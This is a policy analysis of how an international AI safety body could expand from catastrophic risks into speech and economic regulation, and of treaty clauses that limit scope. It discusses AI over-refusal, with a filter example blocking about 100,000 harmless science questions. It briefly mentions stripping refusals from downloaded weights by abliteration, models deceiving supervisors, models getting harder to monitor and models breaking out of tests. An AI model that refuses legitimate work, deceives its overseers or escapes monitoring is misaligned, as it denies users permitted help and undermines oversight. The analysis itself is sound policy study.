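The code's chairs call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. But the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer that rejects the code therefore has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

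Some campaigners already want the category to say more. EPD (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy, welcomed the entry as a "starting point", called it too vague and asked for more precise coverage of elections and civic participation. In an international body, the same idea would have to pass through four decisions:

| Step | Decision needed | Who could block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List mass manipulation as a catastrophic risk | Wording in the treaty or an amendment | A state that the others need as a member; any other state can only stay out |
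| Measure how persuasive models are | The board approves a test | A majority of the board |
| Limit persuasiveness above a set level | The assembly adopts a standard | Just over a third of the members |
| Apply the limit to everyday politics | Regulators and developers choose how to comply | National courts and parliaments |

The last step could happen without anyone banning an opinion. Suppose a volunteer for a small party asks a model to write letters to 5,000 voters, each tailored to the voter's job and neighbourhood. This is ordinary canvassing, but it is also personalised persuasion aimed at a large group. A developer whose model scored too high on the persuasion test could lower the score by training the model to refuse such requests.

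The EU example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the EU never had a catastrophe-only mandate. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code also lists freedom of expression among the interests at stake, so a developer that made its model avoid politics altogether might create a second problem under the code.

Governments discussing frontier risk have mostly left out manipulation. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) singles out cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. At the Security Council in September, Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as the main threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for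 stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Concentration of power would be the easiest of these to extend to manipulation, since mass persuasion is one way to gain power.

Manipulation could also come within the body's scope through its work on loss of control, which would give it good reason to test whether models deceive the people supervising them. The EU code defines deception as behaviour that will "systematically produce false beliefs in others", which describes propaganda equally well. If the board adopted a similar definition, a simple majority could extend the body's scope to persuasion without a treaty negotiation.

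### Refusal rules

A rule that models must refuse to help someone grow anthrax already regulates what a model may output. A body with powers over misuse would probably have such a rule from the start. Governments would agree to it in the treaty, and a state that objected could decline to join.

The rule stays narrow as long as it concerns what an answer enables someone to do. A working recipe for nerve gas is equally dangerous everywhere, whatever the reader believes. A general content standard concerns what an answer will lead people to think or feel, which depends on the audience and on the politics of whoever is judging. Officials can also base a narrow rule on existing technical lists, such as the Australia Group's list of germs and toxins, but they have no comparable list of harmful opinions.

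The next decision is how to test for refusals. The staff would write a large set of dangerous questions, and the board would approve it. They would have to keep most of the questions secret, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. So most governments and the public could not easily tell whether the staff had added questions on other subjects. A majority of the board could reject those additions if its members read the questions.

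Adding new categories openly would require a two-thirds vote in the assembly. Images of child sexual abuse would be the easiest to add, because nearly every country bans them. The international network of government AI safety institutes discussed them at its first meeting in November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). Such images do grave harm, but they do not cause mass casualties. Harder cases would follow. Some members might propose false medical advice during an epidemic, since the WHO's amended regulations already direct states to address misinformation. A government that censors the internet might call software that bypasses its blocks a cyber threat. If the staff presented either one as an update to the existing biological or cyber test, it might need only the board's approval.

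Refusal rules can also affect lawful science even if their scope never widens. Suppose users send a model 10 million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with its new filter for Fable 5.

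Some questions are both useful and dangerous. A researcher who asks which mutations help a bird flu virus attach to human cells may be designing a vaccine, but the answer could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Developers can offer approved researchers a less restricted model, though a scientist at a small university in a poor country may struggle to get approval. A standard that penalized dangerous answers but not wrongful refusals would push developers to refuse too much.

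Users can also remove the refusals from a model whose weights they have downloaded, using a technique called abliteration. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk and also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models. Strictly enforcing a refusal rule would probably require limits on publishing weights, and countries whose companies release open models would have strong reasons to oppose those limits.

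### From incident reports to speech complaints

The twenty-nation appeal calls for shared reporting of "serious safety incidents" but does not define them. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition. The imagined body's board could adopt one by majority vote, and few ministers would pay attention because it would look like a technical matter.

The EU code shows how broadly a regime can define reportable incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days to report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Some discriminatory or abusive answers could fall into this 15-day group. Developers also agree to look for incidents in news stories and social media posts,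 where complaints about speech are common.

The AI body could receive far more reports about speech than about catastrophic risks, because anyone can notice an offensive answer but few people see a model break out of a test. If it received 40 reports a year about hacking or loss of control and 4,000 about insults, false claims and political bias, about 99 percent of its reports would concern speech. The director could then truthfully tell the board that the staff cannot keep up, and ask for ten specialists in media and discrimination. The board could refuse to create the posts, and large contributors could withhold the money.

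Once hired, these specialists would probably start publishing statistics and advice on good practice. In many organizations the staff can do that without a vote, so an unhappy government could only protest or try to cut the programme later. Binding rules would still need two-thirds of the assembly, but advice alone can change what people may say. During the pandemic, for example, YouTube turned WHO advice into a rule for its users.

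The wording governments agreed on in Paris would make it harder for the body to come to regulate content. That wording covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, though the signatories did not decide whether to create a reporting mechanism or what it should cover. Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries notify one another only of incidents significant to global security.

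European practice has also been narrower than the code allows. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. This is encouraging, but the AI Office had been enforcing these rules for less than four months, in a year when AI agents were breaking into real computer systems. Complaints about speech might get more attention in a year with fewer such incidents.

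### Governments that censor at home

China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid output that undermines social stability. A government with such rules could ask the international body to treat dissent as a safety problem. Any member could probably raise the subject, and the others could not easily prevent a debate. But a binding standard would need the votes of two-thirds of the assembly, so just over a third of the members could stop it.

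There is little evidence of such a demand so far. Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, which all punish people for some political posts online, endorsed the September appeal, but its text does not mention controlling speech. EJIL: Talk! found that the main group of developing countries did not mention dignity or freedom in its statement to the UN's July Dialogue, but leaving those words out is very different from asking for censorship.

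Governments could also influence the body through appointments. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that many developing countries stressed states' right to shape the UN's scientific panel, while many Western governments preferred independent experts chosen on merit. If governments picked the AI body's experts, some could appoint people with a broad view of safety and would not need to propose a rule on dissent.

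A proposal to suppress dissent everywhere would almost certainly fail. A rule that a model is safe only if it obeys the law of the country where people use it would have a better chance. It would appear to respect sovereignty, and democracies with their own speech laws, such as Germany, which bans Holocaust denial, might accept it. But a developer might then have to show inspectors that its model refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings with users in China, and by certifying the model as safe, the international body would be approving Chinese censorship.

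Governments that censor may also prefer a treaty that leaves out speech, like the 2012 Dubai telecommunications treaty, because it gives other countries no grounds to criticise them. In September 2026, Russia told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus among governments (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

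### Would disagreement about speech stop all this?

States disagree about speech but have agreed on some content rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely ratified 1966 treaty, requires countries to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to national, racial or religious hatred. When the United States joined in 1992, it rejected any duty to restrict speech that its constitution protects. Each country applies the Covenant through its own law, so the American exemption has been effective.

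An exemption is less useful when companies sell the same model around the world. American courts would not enforce a treaty rule that violated the Constitution, but a developer might still apply a strict foreign standard to everyone because that was cheaper than maintaining several versions. American users could then be affected by a standard that the United States had never accepted. That outcome is far from certain, since developers can adjust their filters for each country.

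Whether free-expression states could block a content standard depends on the treaty's voting rule and on who joins. If the treaty required consensus, any one of them could block it. Under a two-thirds rule they would need allies, and the United States might not be there to vote. President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" in September, according to the headline of Roytburg (2026). The European Union presents itself as a defender of free expression, yet its own code lists manipulation beside weapons.

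### Which route is most likely?

| Rank | Route | Where it would probably stop | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Incident reporting | The vote on binding rules | Statistics and voluntary advice about speech |
| 2 | Manipulation as a listed risk | The treaty negotiations | If it got through, limits on persuasive models |
| 3 | Refusal rules | New categories unrelated to weapons or hacking | Too many refusals in science, few rules on opinion |
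| 4 | Member demand | The assembly vote | Debates and perhaps a weak resolution |

Incident reporting comes first because staff work and board decisions can advance it considerably, and narrow bodies have usually grown through such informal steps. It would also be the weakest form of regulation.

Listing manipulation could lead to binding rules, but this route has to get through more votes. If each of its four steps had an even chance, the whole route would succeed one time in 16. The real odds are probably better, because a majority that wins one vote is likely to win the next. They would also improve if Europe led the negotiations and the United States stayed away.

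Refusal rules will almost certainly exist, and they will almost certainly cause some over-refusal. They rank third because going from restricting dangerous instructions to restricting unwelcome opinions would be a large step and fairly easy to notice, at least for anyone allowed to read the test questions.

Demand from member governments is the least likely route to succeed alone, because the governments most interested in controlling speech are also among the most reluctant to let foreigners judge it. They could have more influence by voting for a broad definition of "incident", which would not require them to mention dissent.

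## How could a catastrophe-only AI body come to regulate the economy?

A catastrophe-only body could come to decide which companies may compete or which countries get computing power. In the same imagined body, the assembly needs a two-thirds vote and the board only a majority.

### A threshold that has to fall

The likeliest route requires no bad faith. Suppose the treaty covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP because, when governments sign it, only models of that size can guide an amateur through making a virus more dangerous. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so each year they need less computation to reach the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

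compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3, a common estimate for r. At that rate, the dangerous ability would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. The body would have to lower its threshold to that level or let developers build such models unseen.

The true rate is probably higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the rate lies between 2 and 50. The estimate includes post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, puts the rate at about 20. This rate measures how fast the computing power needed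 to match an existing ability falls, which is the relevant measure when the dangerous level of ability stays the same.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | The older common estimate | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10²³ FLOP |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.25 × 10²² FLOP |

These figures are very uncertain, partly because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used. Epoch AI's range alone would put the three-year requirement anywhere between 8 × 10²⁰ and 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help much less in small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold, so the requirement may fall more slowly as it gets lower.

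*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the cost of running models. Even at that rate, the requirement would fall about 16-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would soon no longer cover the danger it was meant for.

### How many developers would each threshold cover?

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 models each. Only xAI and Anthropic appeared to have a model above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds in later years. Dividing its median forecasts by 2.75 gives a rough number of developers. The best figure for 10²³ FLOP is a count in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

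| Threshold | Models above it | Rough number of developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (forecast for the end of 2026) | 9 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (forecast for the end of 2026) | 28 |
| 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 (May 2025) | 120 |

The last row is especially rough. The count is old and leaves out unannounced models, but large companies also release many small models, which would reduce the number of separate developers. Still, if the requirement fell tenfold a year, a body that kept up with a single danger for three years could go from covering about 9 developers to more than 100. At the threefold rate, it would cover somewhat more than 28.

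More models would cross the threshold even if it stayed the same, because companies keep training larger ones. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, which would mean roughly 30 developers.

A training run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). A body that regulated runs of this size would deal with start-ups and university groups. A 30-person company that trained a model to draft contracts in Portuguese might have to file reports and admit inspectors under a treaty its government signed to control a few giant laboratories.

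This is deepening, because the body would still be working on the danger it was created to prevent. It would feel like widening to the company, because international inspectors would now be supervising contract software. The company's complaint would be fair if its model could not help anyone make a virus, since a compute threshold measures the size of a training run and not what the model can do.

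Companies also push thresholds upward. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the European Union to raise its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to ease the burden on local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the European Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. But the EU's threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, so it makes sense to raise it as models grow, whereas a body guarding against one fixed danger would have to lower its threshold.

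### From training to everyday use

Running a model is getting cheaper too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a model with downloadable weights built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If the cost fell at the rate Roodman measured, each attack would cost about $77 a year later.

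Rules on training do little about a model that people have already downloaded. Members might therefore ask the body to monitor what customers run in data centres, which serve hackers as well as banks and hospitals. The purpose would still be to prevent a catastrophe, but the body would supervise ordinary business users as well as AI developers.

### Chip registers and commercial secrets

To enforce a training limit, inspectors need to know where the chips are. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency to prevent superintelligence. Governments would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would report the chips' type, number and location at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before anyone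 moved AI chips, even within a country.

The limit is low partly because a given model needs fewer chips over time, which is also why training thresholds fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculated that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors therefore have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing power, or a large share from the start.

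A register like this would contain valuable business information. If a company moved 50,000 chips from serving customers to a single cluster in March, a rival could guess that it was training a new model for release later that year. The draft treaty would also require developers to submit their training code before starting runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. That code might contain methods for training a model with a tenth of the usual computation. A leak would hurt the company and help others build dangerous models with less computation, which would force the body to lower its threshold again.

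The register could also draw the body into economic policy even if nothing leaked. The staff would know more about the AI industry than anyone else, and members would ask for reports on who owned the computing power. A board majority could approve a yearly report on its concentration, and some members might then propose steering new chips toward countries that had few. Under the draft treaty, the agency already authorizes every sale of AI chips, with a presumption of approval for sales among members. If the assembly changed this presumption, it could use the tracking system to ration chips.

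### Licences that decide who may compete

If developers need a licence to train or release advanced models, the body affects who can sell them. Under the draft treaty, a developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend its review any number of times, and governments may appeal only if the delays are excessive. For a company racing to release a product, four extra months could be nearly as bad as a refusal. Large companies would probably get licences faster, since they can hire full-time staff to prepare applications.

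The draft would let two-thirds of a 15-member council make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions are sensible, because a model that reads X-rays is unlikely to take over the world. But an exception could be worth billions to an industry, and governments on the council would face lobbying from their own carmakers. After a few such votes, the council would be choosing which industries could use large models, and it would need staff who understood their markets.

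*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews some proposals that go much further, in which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a second threshold. In two of these plans the threshold is 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than the compute used to train many commercial models now in use. The laboratory would have a monopoly on advanced AI. If governments wrote that monopoly into the treaty, it would not be mission creep, but it would confirm the fears of anyone who expected the body to take over an industry.

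A licensing body could also start to treat a company's popularity as a danger. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission, proposes a way to measure a model's "reach" so that the EU can consider it when classifying models. One concern it raises is that biases matter more when many people use a model. The reach criterion may suit the EU's broad law, but a catastrophe-only body that adopted it would be regulating companies partly based on how many people use their models.

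### Promises of access

Stauffacher's ICT4Peace design offers poorer countries open models and shared computing centres in return for accepting binding rules. Stauffacher warns that without this offer, the countries with the technology will seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

He also points out that donated computers are useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers, so he recommends financing them all together. That is good development policy, but it means that a promise of computer time can grow into support for power plants and universities. In his plan, development banks and other funds would pay for much of this, and a UN scientific panel would review the compute threshold. Separating funding from review would prevent one secretariat from controlling the whole programme.

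The AI body would be more likely to grow if it ran the programme itself. In a body with 150 members, perhaps ten would have companies building the most advanced models. The other 140 would gain more directly from aid than from inspections, and could refuse to pay for more inspectors unless the aid budget grew too, much as IAEA members linked safeguards to technical cooperation. Ministries that relied on the computing centres would defend them, and so would the staff who ran them.

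The body could also face a conflict of interest over open models. If it had helped 60 countries build health services on one of them, its staff would be reluctant to announce that criminals could use the same model to design a pathogen.

### "A new form of gatekeeping"

The United States worries mainly about burdens on its industry, a complaint it repeats throughout its 2025 Action Plan. If inspectors divided their time by computing power, they would spend most of it on American data centres. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

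Many developing countries fear that AI rules would keep them out. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar statements from that month's meetings. Nigeria said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access.

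Their governments disagreed about the remedy. Barbados wanted every state to have a say in the rules. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was closer to the American position and argued that government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create.

A falling threshold makes the fear of exclusion more reasonable. Any plausible threshold would cover the leading American and Chinese companies from the start, so lowering it would mostly add smaller competitors, including firms in countries that are trying to catch up. If reports, tests and security cost $2 million per model, they would add 0.4 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, but would cost four times as much as a $500,000 run.

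The two fears also lead to different demands. American negotiators would want fewer inspections and lighter duties, while many developing countries would want a larger aid programme. A compromise could meet both demands and leave a body that spent most of its money on development and did little to prevent catastrophes.

### Can better design keep the burden down?

One answer is to regulate models by what they can do instead of by how much computation they took to build. The company with the contract software could then avoid further duties by showing that its model couldn't provide useful information about viruses. Experts including Yoshua Bengio have supported a similar right of rebuttal in the EU. Stauffacher's threshold already includes a test of what a model can do.

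Tests of a model's abilities are not yet reliable enough to replace a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can significantly change the result. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that does well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. And since nobody can test a model before it is trained, the body would still need a way to know which training runs to watch. The best arrangement may be to require a short notification above a low compute threshold, and to impose costly duties only on developers whose models show a dangerous ability. This would spare most small firms, though it would give more power to the people who design the tests.

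Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A threshold covering models within a factor of ten of that run would catch about 15 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the body's workload steady, but it would miss dangerous abilities once they became cheap to train. Once the largest run reached 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁷, so it would not cover a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, even though that model could still help someone make a virus.

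National authorities could do the inspections, so that companies would not have to show their code to foreigners. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of national AI safety institutes that would oversee audits and have the authority to pause development. This would reduce the size of the international staff and their access to secrets. But the United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's word that their own laboratories have passed inspection, so the institutes might have to let foreign experts observe at least some tests.

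Confidentiality rules would help protect whatever information still had to cross borders. Under the draft treaty, the agency could share details of a declared training run only if it found a violation. Both the inspected country and the country that asked for a surprise inspection would have to approve the inspectors. But the draft calls only for the agency to "take precautions" with commercial secrets, whereas it makes revealing a whistleblower's identity a violation. Companies would probably want equally firm protection for their code.

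### Which economic effects are part of the job?

Any limit that works has some economic costs. A developer whose model can help make a bioweapon will lose money while it fixes the problem, and its competitors may benefit. The body takes up economic policy when it makes a decision that the danger does not require, not whenever its decisions have economic consequences.

| Effect of preventing a catastrophe | Mission creep |
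| --- | --- |
| Delaying a model until its developer fixes a dangerous ability | Delaying it so that a competitor can catch up |
| Lowering the threshold because the same ability now takes less computation | Lowering it to collect more fees |
| Keeping a register of large chip clusters | Using the register to divide chips among countries, if the treaty did not provide for this |
| Refusing a licence because thieves could steal the model | Refusing it because the company already has too many customers |
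| Supplying the computer time that the treaty promised | Adding power plants and universities without a new agreement |

A ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty is a harder case. The draft treaty presumes that the agency will refuse such sales, which could do more damage to a country's economy than anything in the right-hand column. But without some such restriction, a developer could avoid the rules by moving its training abroad. The ban would therefore be part of the original task, though a country outside the treaty would have good reason to call it an embargo.

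## Which treaty clauses could hold an AI body to its scope?

Diplomats have been writing limits into treaties for a century, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have plenty of wording to copy. Most of that wording prevents formal expansion better than informal expansion.

### Lists, exclusions and reserved powers

A closed list of subjects is the clearest limit. The NPT Briefing Book's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) defines "special fissionable materials" as plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but lets the Board of Governors add others "from time to time". In 1999 the board considered neptunium and americium, which could also be used in a weapon. It could have added both but chose voluntary reporting and monitoring instead, so an open-ended list does not always grow. The WHO's old list of diseases had no provision for additions, and it was useless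 against SARS.

An exclusion clause states what is outside a body's scope. For example, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes "matters relating to national defence". The Dubai telecommunications treaty excluded content without defining it, whereas the Pandemic Agreement specifies which orders WHO officials may not give.

How much an exclusion clause restrains a body depends heavily on its verb. The UN Charter does not authorize the organization "to intervene" in matters that are essentially domestic. South Africa relied on this clause in 1946, when India complained to the General Assembly about its treatment of people of Indian origin. The Assembly debated the complaint anyway and passed a resolution, and most members did not regard this as intervening. A clause that barred an AI body from regulating speech would likewise leave the body free to study speech, rank models by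 it and recommend standards.

A treaty can also reserve powers to its members. The WTO's main agreement on goods lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as war. In 2022 WTO panels rejected the American use of this clause to justify tariffs on steel and aluminium. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) describes an American proposal under which a panel would record that a government had invoked the clause, without reviewing its reasons. This would protect sovereignty very well, but in an AI treaty it would let a government exempt any data centre, including the military laboratories that other members would most want to inspect, by calling it a security matter.

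### Who has to agree to a change?

An amendment to the WTO's rules on decision-making, or to its amendment procedure, takes effect only if every member accepts it. A group of members that wants to add its own agreement to the WTO's treaties needs the consensus of all members. Naidu calls this consensus rule "doubly locked", because changing it would also require every member's acceptance.

The WTO's consensus requirement has formally held. Twice in 2025, its General Council failed to reach consensus on adding an agreement on electronic commerce. Sixty-six members concluded the agreement in 2026 anyway and now run it under interim arrangements with the WTO's support, so the organization has taken on new work without any change to its treaties.

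The Chemical Weapons Convention's Article XV is less strict, because it can bind a government to an amendment it never accepted. One negative vote defeats an amendment. But if a majority of all members votes yes and nobody votes no, the amendment binds everyone, including governments that abstained or sent no delegate, once the governments that voted yes have ratified it.

### The fast route for technical annexes

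Article XV has a quicker procedure for changing the convention's technical annexes. A member sends its proposal to the director-general, who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If no member objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands. An objection sends the proposal to the conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces it, and no member can opt out.

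The drafters limited this route to "administrative or technical" matters, but required every change to the lists of chemicals to go through it. They excluded the rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice in another's territory. If members disagree about whether a proposal is technical, the conference decides, so a large majority can overrule a government that considers the change political.

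The lists mainly determine what factories must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The ban is broader, because governments promise not to use any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one that nobody has invented yet. An AI treaty could copy this division. Governments would make a broad promise to prevent catastrophes, while the body inspected only the activities on a list.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals in November 2019, China Daily reported, 22 years after the convention took effect. They adopted one proposal from Russia and one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. The three governments had submitted theirs in October 2018, according to the Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. Thirteen months is quick for a treaty, but if the computation needed for a dangerous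 AI model fell tenfold a year, it would drop by more than 90 percent in that time.

So the convention has grown slowly through its annex, and its most disputed expansion bypassed Article XV. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, identify who had used such weapons in Syria. Until then its inspectors had established only whether an attack had happened. Russia argued that the new role required an amendment, which it could have blocked with a single vote. The majority replied that the convention already gave members the power to ensure compliance. The new role was useful and close to the original purpose, but the strict amendment rule did not protect the outvoted states.

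### Can a treaty forbid amendment by interpretation?

Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement is meant to hold the WTO to its scope. Three-quarters of the members may adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty, but this power "shall not be used in a manner that would undermine the amendment provisions". Naidu concludes that members could not use an interpretation to rewrite the consensus rule.

The bar is less helpful when members disagree about what the existing words mean. Naidu treats the American proposal on security as a proper use of Article IX:2, because it would settle the meaning of a clause already in the treaty. A government that had won its case under the old reading might well call the proposal an amendment. The bar also applies only to formal interpretations, so it does not stop a secretariat from gradually changing its practice without asking for one.

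### Budgets and expiry dates

The IAEA's Statute separates kinds of spending. Members' dues cover staff, meetings and safeguards, while fees and voluntary contributions can pay for the materials and equipment the agency supplies. The budget needs a two-thirds vote. The Statute also sets the principle that permanent staff be kept "to a minimum", although the agency now employs about 2,500 people.

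An AI treaty's budget clause would have to cover gifts as well as members' dues, or donors could pay for expansion. Under the IAEA Statute, gifts go into a general fund that the board may spend as it chooses, with the General Conference's approval. The agency's nuclear security programme has relied heavily on voluntary money.

A sunset clause ends a treaty on a set date unless the members renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely, and the countries without nuclear weapons gave up a recurring chance to bargain. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a firmer end date. When it expired in February 2026, the limits on those weapons ended too, which was a serious loss to accept for the chance to start again.

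Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI developers who expected a treaty to lapse could use its last months to prepare a rapid expansion, and that lobbyists could concentrate on the renewal vote. An expiry date on each addition to an AI body's work would therefore be safer than one on the whole treaty.

### Judges and the right to leave

The IAEA's Statute sends unresolved disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but a member cannot sue the agency there. The UN's 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities offers a better model, in which the court settles disagreements between the UN and a member with an advisory opinion that both sides have agreed in advance to accept as "decisive". The court gave one in 1999, after Malaysian courts had allowed a libel case against a UN expert. An AI treaty could improve on this by letting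 an outvoted member start the case itself.

Judges can also exceed a mandate, or governments may at least believe they have. The United States complained for years that the WTO's appeals judges were inventing obligations, and it blocked new appointments until the appeals court stopped working in December 2019.

Arms-control treaties usually let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Each government judges this for itself, but the wording suits a military threat better than a complaint that an AI body has started grading chatbots for bias. Other members may also dispute the withdrawal. Finke notes that the UN does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government worried about mission creep would find the IAEA's Statute more useful, because since 1962 it has let any member leave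 without giving a reason.

### A tight lock or a flexible annex?

Suppose a treaty with 150 members fixes its compute threshold in the main text, and every member must ratify a change. If each has a 99 percent chance of ratifying within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all 150 will ratify is about 22 percent (0.99¹⁵⁰). If the threshold is in an annex, a board can change it in weeks, but the same board might also extend it from training models to running them.

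In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas worry more about a treaty being too rigid than too loose. They warn that a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules on AI for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend. They prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty whose members work out most of the details later in protocols. It would set firm duties where states already agree and list the protocols that members must negotiate.

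That plan would give some protection to a state worried about its sovereignty, since the state could decline any protocol. But the convention would cover a large share of AI policy from the start, potentially including deepfakes, discrimination and the sharing of benefits, and its standing bodies would keep all of these on the agenda. The plan might also be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN's climate convention and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it, though the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect within four months of its parent convention.

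A narrow treaty can reduce the problem by putting facts that change quickly, such as test methods and most numbers, in an annex and keeping choices that don't need to change quickly, such as subjects and voting rules, in the main text. The compute threshold fits neither place well. It is a technical number, but lowering it far enough can extend a body's authority from about ten companies to more than a hundred.

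### What the draft AI treaties provide

*International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos's 2023 review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, left open what rules should govern changes to a body's mandate. Later drafts have mostly favoured flexibility.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a narrow purpose, to prevent AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. But it lets the new agency elaborate and modify the definition of "dangerous AI activities" through its work. The agency's director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of regulated chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the 15-member Executive Council approved them.

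The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those voting. Ten members would make a quorum, so six governments could bind every party. The United States and China would have permanent seats but no vetoes. Exemptions would need a two-thirds vote, so they could be harder to obtain than new restrictions.

The power over research could affect speech directly. The agency would class each restricted subject as "controlled" or "banned", and governments would have to prohibit people from teaching or publishing banned research. Restricted subjects would include more efficient ways to train AI and approaches to AI beyond machine learning. A procedure for updating technical definitions could therefore change what a university may teach.

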